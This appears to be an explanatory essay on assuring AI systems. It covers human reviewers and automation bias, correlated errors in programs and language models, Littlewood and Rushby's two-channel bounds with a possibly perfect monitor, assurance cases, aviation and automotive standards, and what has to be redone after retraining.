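If reviewers check a random 1% of answers ($s = 1\%$) and notice 80% of the faults in them ($d = 80\%$), a fault that affects 300 answers has a 91% chance of being caught at least once, and the developers can then fix its cause. Random sampling is also the right way to estimate a model's overall error rate, but it cannot filter out most individual errors.

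### Improving the reviewer's chances

One defence against automation bias is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Fogliato and colleagues tested answering first with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore keeps reviewers more independent, but it also leads them to reject some good advice, and it takes about as long as doing the task without a model.

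Planted errors are meant to counter the rarity effect. Airports already use software that inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, adding 110 planted errors per 1,000 outputs raises the share of errors to about 10% and gives reviewers 11% more work. The evidence that this makes people more alert is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success with planted targets, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence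 effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) presents a meta-analysis of how feedback influences people's thresholds.

Planting errors in the outputs is useful even if it does not make reviewers more alert, because it shows how often they miss errors. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has an estimated miss rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

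Double reading should help a great deal in theory. If each of two readers misses 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%. But readers tend to find the same errors difficult. Suppose 70% of errors are easy, and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 30% are hard, and each reader misses 55%. Each still misses 20% overall, but the share that both miss is

$$0.7 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.55^2 \approx 9\%.$$

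The second reader has cut the misses by about half instead of four-fifths. If either reader can reject an output, false alarms also increase, so breast screening programmes often settle disagreements through another reader or a discussion. The readers must also work separately, because a second reader who sees the first one's verdict may adopt it.

Reviewing everything twice is expensive, so organisations try to send reviewers only the cases that need them. If half of all errors fall in the 1% of outputs with the highest risk scores, reviewers who read that 1% and notice 80% of the errors in it will catch 40% of all errors, compared with 0.8% from a random sample of the same size. MASAI used risk scores this way to decide which scans got a second reader.

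Routing works only if the score identifies the likely errors. In See's study, inspectors rated their confidence in each decision, and a second inspector re-examined the parts that the first was unsure about. In the final results, this was neither effective nor efficient, although early observations had suggested that it might improve accuracy. The method probably failed because inspectors are often confident when they overlook a defect. Neural networks can also be wrong with high confidence, so a model's confidence scores need testing before anyone uses them for routing, and people should still review a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

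Cancer would still be rare in the scans radiologists read even if AI handled many of the others. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's calculation that if AI removed half of all scans from radiologists' workload, the share of the remaining scans with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

Reviewers can also work faster and more accurately if the model supplies evidence that is easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced mistaken trust when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze. When an explanation was as hard to follow as the maze, people had little reason to use it.

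A chatbot that answers questions about a contract can help the reviewer by quoting the exact clause and linking to its place in the document. The reviewer can then confirm in seconds that the clause exists, but still has to consider whether another clause overrides it. A coding agent can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A long argument written by the model is less helpful, and the unreadable first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme example. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch recommended showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these measures.

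### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

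The law is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. It requires double reading, so nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

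Ben Green objects to this whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argues as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Experiments show that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person in charge.
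4. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that built it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments on automation bias support his second step, but MASAI is a clear exception. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case and a target to meet lacks at least the necessary understanding. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes treating the overseers as fallible too and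 building checks on them into the institutions that employ them.

Human reviewers also do more than catch errors. An official can listen to someone whose circumstances are missing from the data and can answer for the decision in person. That is a good reason to keep a person involved even if that person misses a large share of errors, but it does not justify counting them as a safety measure.

Green's demand for evidence could force an agency to keep a bad manual process for years while it studies a better automated one, and nobody asked for such evidence before letting officials decide alone. But an agency could gather evidence faster by planting a few hundred known errors in a trial run and publishing the share that its reviewers caught. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and does not specifically require such a test, so an agency could claim to have human oversight whether its reviewers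 catch 90% of errors or 20%.

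## Combining checks into one assurance argument

If an automatic check misses 10% of a network's errors, and a reviewer who sees everything it accepts misses 20%, multiplying the two rates suggests that 2% of errors reach the user. But the two stages tend to miss the same errors, so the true figure is usually higher, and nobody can calculate it from the two rates alone. An engineer can measure the two stages together, or make one of them so simple that it may never fail, in which case a version of the multiplication becomes valid.

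### Programs that fail together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Its inventors hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the classic test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They collected 27 versions from programmers at two universities and ran them on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more than expected if failures were independent. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes their conclusion that independence can be rejected with 99% confidence, at least for the problem they studied.

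Programmers who never meet can still find the same inputs difficult. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that a program from team A fails on input $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for team B. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the chance that both programs fail on a random input as

$$P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails}) + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

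The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate you would get by multiplying their individual failure rates.

If either program can prevent an accident, the pair in this example is still ten times safer than one program. Littlewood and Rushby think people have been too negative about such designs. They point out that Airbus had flown such flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure where it used diverse versions. But nobody knows how to estimate the benefit for a particular system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments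 cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the low failure rates aircraft need, presumably because joint failures take even longer to observe than single ones.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. If the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than programs from separate teams.

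### Language models that share mistakes

Using a different company's model as a checker does not guarantee different mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
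|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The answer keys for such tests also contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. This probably makes the errors of the most accurate models look more similar than they are. But Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

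Mistakes that a checker shares with the producer increase $m$, the fraction of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Suppose a judge model answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. It is wrong on 15% of all questions, and each question has three wrong options. If its mistakes were independent of the producer's, it would accept 5% of the producer's errors. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the producer gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30%.

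Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects correct answers to any question it gets wrong itself. The researchers recommend measuring each judge's error rates on each model against known answers.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it could plausibly have no design faults.

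They call a channel *perfect* if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the complex channel's probability of failure on demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If either channel can make the system safe, then

$$P(\text{system fails on a random demand}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
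2. A perfect simple channel never fails, so the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
4. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fact about its design, and it is the same for every demand. Learning this fact does not change the chance that the complex channel fails on the next random demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

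The last step is not valid for two ordinary channels. If one fails on a demand, the demand is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$. The 1% is the chance that the simple channel misses any failures at all, not the share of failures it misses. If it is imperfect, it could miss all of them. Over 100,000 demands, a system with independent failures at a rate of $10^{-5}$ would have a 63% chance of failing at least once. Here that chance is at most 1%, but if the simple channel does miss every failure, the operator would see about 100.

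The complex channel can be a neural network, since the argument requires only its measured failure probability. The simple channel can be an output checker, in which case $p_B$ is the chance that the checker is unsound or that its specification allows something dangerous. If an attacker can make the network fail at will, $p_A$ is 1 and the bound is no better than 1%.

Some faults could affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may start to doubt the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for shared faults and assume that the system always fails if one exists:

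$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

They suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes of failure. The bound in the example then rises to about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Reducing both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$ would shrink their product to $10^{-8}$, but the bound would stay just above $10^{-5}$. At that point, more work on the checker's code is less useful than rechecking the specification or a sensor that both channels use.

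### Where the 1% could come from

Realistic random tests can estimate the complex channel's failure probability, at least down to about $10^{-4}$. No test gives the probability that a checker is imperfect, so assessors have to judge it from how simple the checker is, whether someone has formally verified it, whether the proof covers the compiled code or only the design, and how well the specification captures the danger. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible, but they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities and say they chose 1% to be very conservative.

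A track record for similar checkers would help, but it would have to be long. If ten successes in ten attempts give a development method an 11/12 chance of another success, the same reasoning requires 98 perfect checkers in a row for a 99% chance that the next one is perfect. It is also hard to know that a checker was perfect, since bugs were found even in Lean's kernel, which is small and widely used.

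A channel that has one critical failure in testing can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby write that it must then be replaced entirely. This rule is strict, but a developer who repaired each fault and kept claiming a 1% chance of imperfection would be ignoring evidence about how well the team builds checkers.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo showed how to "multiply the claims and add the doubts" without assuming that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. Someone who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90% confident of the same for $p_B$, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect",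 meaning that it may have faults but almost never fails.

### Monitors that intervene needlessly

A network that drives a car works continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour. A monitor that can stop the car adds a new danger, because it may act when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give a separate bound for each kind of failure:

$$\text{rate of missed dangers} \le M_1 + F_A\,P_1, \qquad \text{rate of needless interventions} \le M_2 + F_B\,P_2.$$

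Here $F_A$ is how often the network breaks a safety rule, and $P_1$ is the probability that the monitor can miss a violation. $P_2$ is the probability that the monitor can intervene needlessly, and $F_B$ is how often it would do so if it can. $M_1$ and $M_2$ cover equipment that the network and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the network breaks a rule once in 10,000 hours and $P_1$ is one in 1,000. Leaving aside shared equipment, the system misses a danger at most once in 10 million hours. The network's reliability does not reduce needless interventions, because the monitor can cause them alone. If $P_2$ is also one in 1,000, and a faulty monitor would intervene needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the system intervenes needlessly at most once in a million hours. Designers should multiply each rate by the harm such a failure would do. One needless intervention in a million hours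 may be acceptable if it turns on a warning light but may be too many if it applies full braking on a motorway.

An American Airlines flight in May 1997 shows how harmful a needless intervention can be. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that the equipment carrying the data had failed. It triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were fighting to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but implausible data was a poor sign of a fault.

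Making a monitor less sensitive can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning system was set to ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed, a rule probably meant to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

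They do not apply the idea of perfection to the link between what a monitor measures and the danger. That link can work well on some occasions and badly on others, so it has a reliability. The same is true of a monitor that relies on a network to detect pedestrians, even if the monitor's own code is perfect.

### Guarding the network or gaining confidence in it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the best way to use AI in critical systems is to trust it as little as possible. Engineers gain confidence in a critical component by understanding almost completely how it works and how it can fail. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so conventional software that people do understand should guard it. The system should have several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident.

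*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls aligning opaque models intractable and urges engineers to aim for using AI safely rather than making the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby expect training to leave huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. Their argument is strong where a simple guard exists, such as a maximum dose on an insulin pump, because the guard works equally well against defects that nobody has found.

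This argument is weaker where the guard needs to understand the world. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that a self-driving car builds its model of the surroundings with machine learning, and that the dependability view offers no way to assure that model's accuracy. A lidar program can detect solid objects without a network, but it can't predict that a child is about to run into the road. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may then need AI of its own, preferably of a different kind from the main system. Nobody could plausibly call such a guard perfect, so the probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied and the covariance matters again.

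Some of the confidence then has to come from the learned component. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes measuring properties such as a sensor's accuracy and stating how uncertain the measurement is. The paper also treats safety as meaningful mainly for a whole system, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Littlewood and Rushby's formula uses both measurement of the network, which gives $p_A$, and analysis of the guard, which gives $p_B$. For pedestrian detection, there is often no believable $p_B$, so the assurance argument depends almost entirely on measuring the network.

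General-purpose language models are harder still to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard to specify for much office work and that checking it will probably take more AI. They want AI checkers to differ from the systems being checked and to be demonstrably more reliable. This is possible when checking an output is easier than producing it, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing another company's model is not enough to make a checker different.

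### Writing the argument down

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system has some property, together with the evidence. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. For the car with a braking monitor, the main claim might be that the car never hits a stationary obstacle when travelling at up to 20 metres per second. It could rest on these claims:

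| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The braking rule prevents collisions if the sensors and brakes stay within stated limits | Machine-checked proof |
| The monitor's program follows the rule and always runs on time | Formal verification and timing analysis |
| The sensors never overestimate the gap by more than the allowed margin | Trials in the approved conditions |
| The brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s² | Brake tests |
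| Nothing else could cause such a collision | Hazard analysis |

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the supporting claims are. The last row is there because, without it, the other claims could all be true and the car could still crash from a cause missing from the list, such as a monitor without power.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model arguments for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish two kinds. A test in which a wet road reduced braking to 4 m/s² would be evidence that the claim about the brakes is false. If it turned out that engineers had tested only new brake pads, the claim could still be true, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

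Evidence is useful only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures such as

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)},$$

where $e$ is the evidence and $c$ the claim. Suppose a correct monitor always passes a set of tests, but half of all faulty monitors would pass too. The measure is then 0.33. If only 1% of faulty monitors would pass, it is 0.98. They rarely recommend putting real numbers into the formula, but asking how often a bad system would have produced the same evidence is a good habit.

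People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having someone build a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false. In their view, a case is good enough when someone has examined every known doubt and a thorough search has found no others that would change the conclusion.

### What certifiers and standards ask for

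Aviation already accepts the idea of a simple monitor for a complex system. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidelines under which a function at Level A, the most demanding level, can combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. The industry wrote those guidelines for conventional systems. Regulators and standards bodies are now working out what to ask of learned components:

| Document | Status | What it asks of the check | What it asks of the network |
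|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper of the European aviation regulator, EASA | Second issue published in March 2024; EASA opened a first formal proposal for comment in November 2025 | Monitoring of the operating domain, and extra protection where doubts about the network remain | Evidence about its requirements, training data, performance on new data, stability and explainability |
| Roadmap of the American regulator, the FAA | First version published in 2024 | No detailed requirements | No detailed requirements; separate treatment of networks that keep learning in service |
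| ARP6983/ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | In development | Independent verification | A documented development process |
| ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance for aircraft | Industry practice, revised in 2021 | A trustworthy monitor, switch and recovery function | Comparatively little, because the monitor limits its behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard | Protective measures in the surrounding system and monitoring in use | Safety requirements, suitable data, testing and a written assurance argument |

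ASTM F3269 is closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's approach. EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 also call for evidence about the network, so a developer must examine the training data even if the monitor is excellent. A developer who follows one of these documents still has to persuade the authority that approves the particular product.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, see the aviation documents as agreeing on one pattern: an independent monitor, hard limits on the learned component, and human oversight. They go further in their abstract, writing that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". That is too strong, because their own list consists largely of concept papers, roadmaps, research and a proposed rule, and they acknowledge that these do not form a single certification regime. They work for a company that builds a system on this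 pattern, so they have an interest in the stronger reading.

US regulators are taking cautious steps. In its 2024 assessment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety. In September 2026, the FAA introduced its first AI system for managing airspace, but human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### What has to be redone after retraining

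Retraining replaces the network, but it does not invalidate the whole assurance case. What survives depends on whether the evidence was about the network:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that an output checker is sound | Still valid if the checker and specification are unchanged |
| Proof about a runtime monitor | Still valid if the assumed limits, such as the car's maximum acceleration, still hold |
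| The network's measured failure probability | Needs new trials |
| Miss rates of imperfect checkers and human reviewers | Need new measurements, because the new network makes different errors |
| Proofs about the network, including closed-loop certificates | Need new proofs or another run of the verifier |
| Measured limits on perception errors | Need new data from the approved conditions |

A possibly perfect checker greatly reduces the testing needed after retraining. To show a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ by testing alone, the rule of three requires about 150,000 clean trials of every new network. If the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect and $C$ is $10^{-5}$, the network only has to be shown to fail on no more than about one demand in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean trials. The developer can use the same checker for every version, but the main claim still needs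 another review each time. A new network may drive closer to the monitor's limits and cause more needless braking, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

Engineers can start by running the old and new networks on the same recorded inputs, which takes little effort and shows where the behaviour has changed. This can't replace new trials, because the new network may lead the system into situations that the recordings do not contain.

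Updates are easiest to manage when a developer makes them deliberately, between periods of use. Delseny and colleagues restricted their analysis of certification to networks that finish learning before they enter service. A network that kept learning in service could change after every test. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues provide templates that include an argument about change, with claims that each agreed change is adequate and that the organisation can implement and deploy it correctly.

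A company that builds on another firm's language model may have no control over the model's updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a provider can change the model without notice, whereas a traditional safety case assumes that the approved version stays fixed. The company can ask for a fixed version and a warning before the provider withdraws it, or run the model itself if the weights are available. If it can do neither, its measured error rates may come from a version its customers no longer use.
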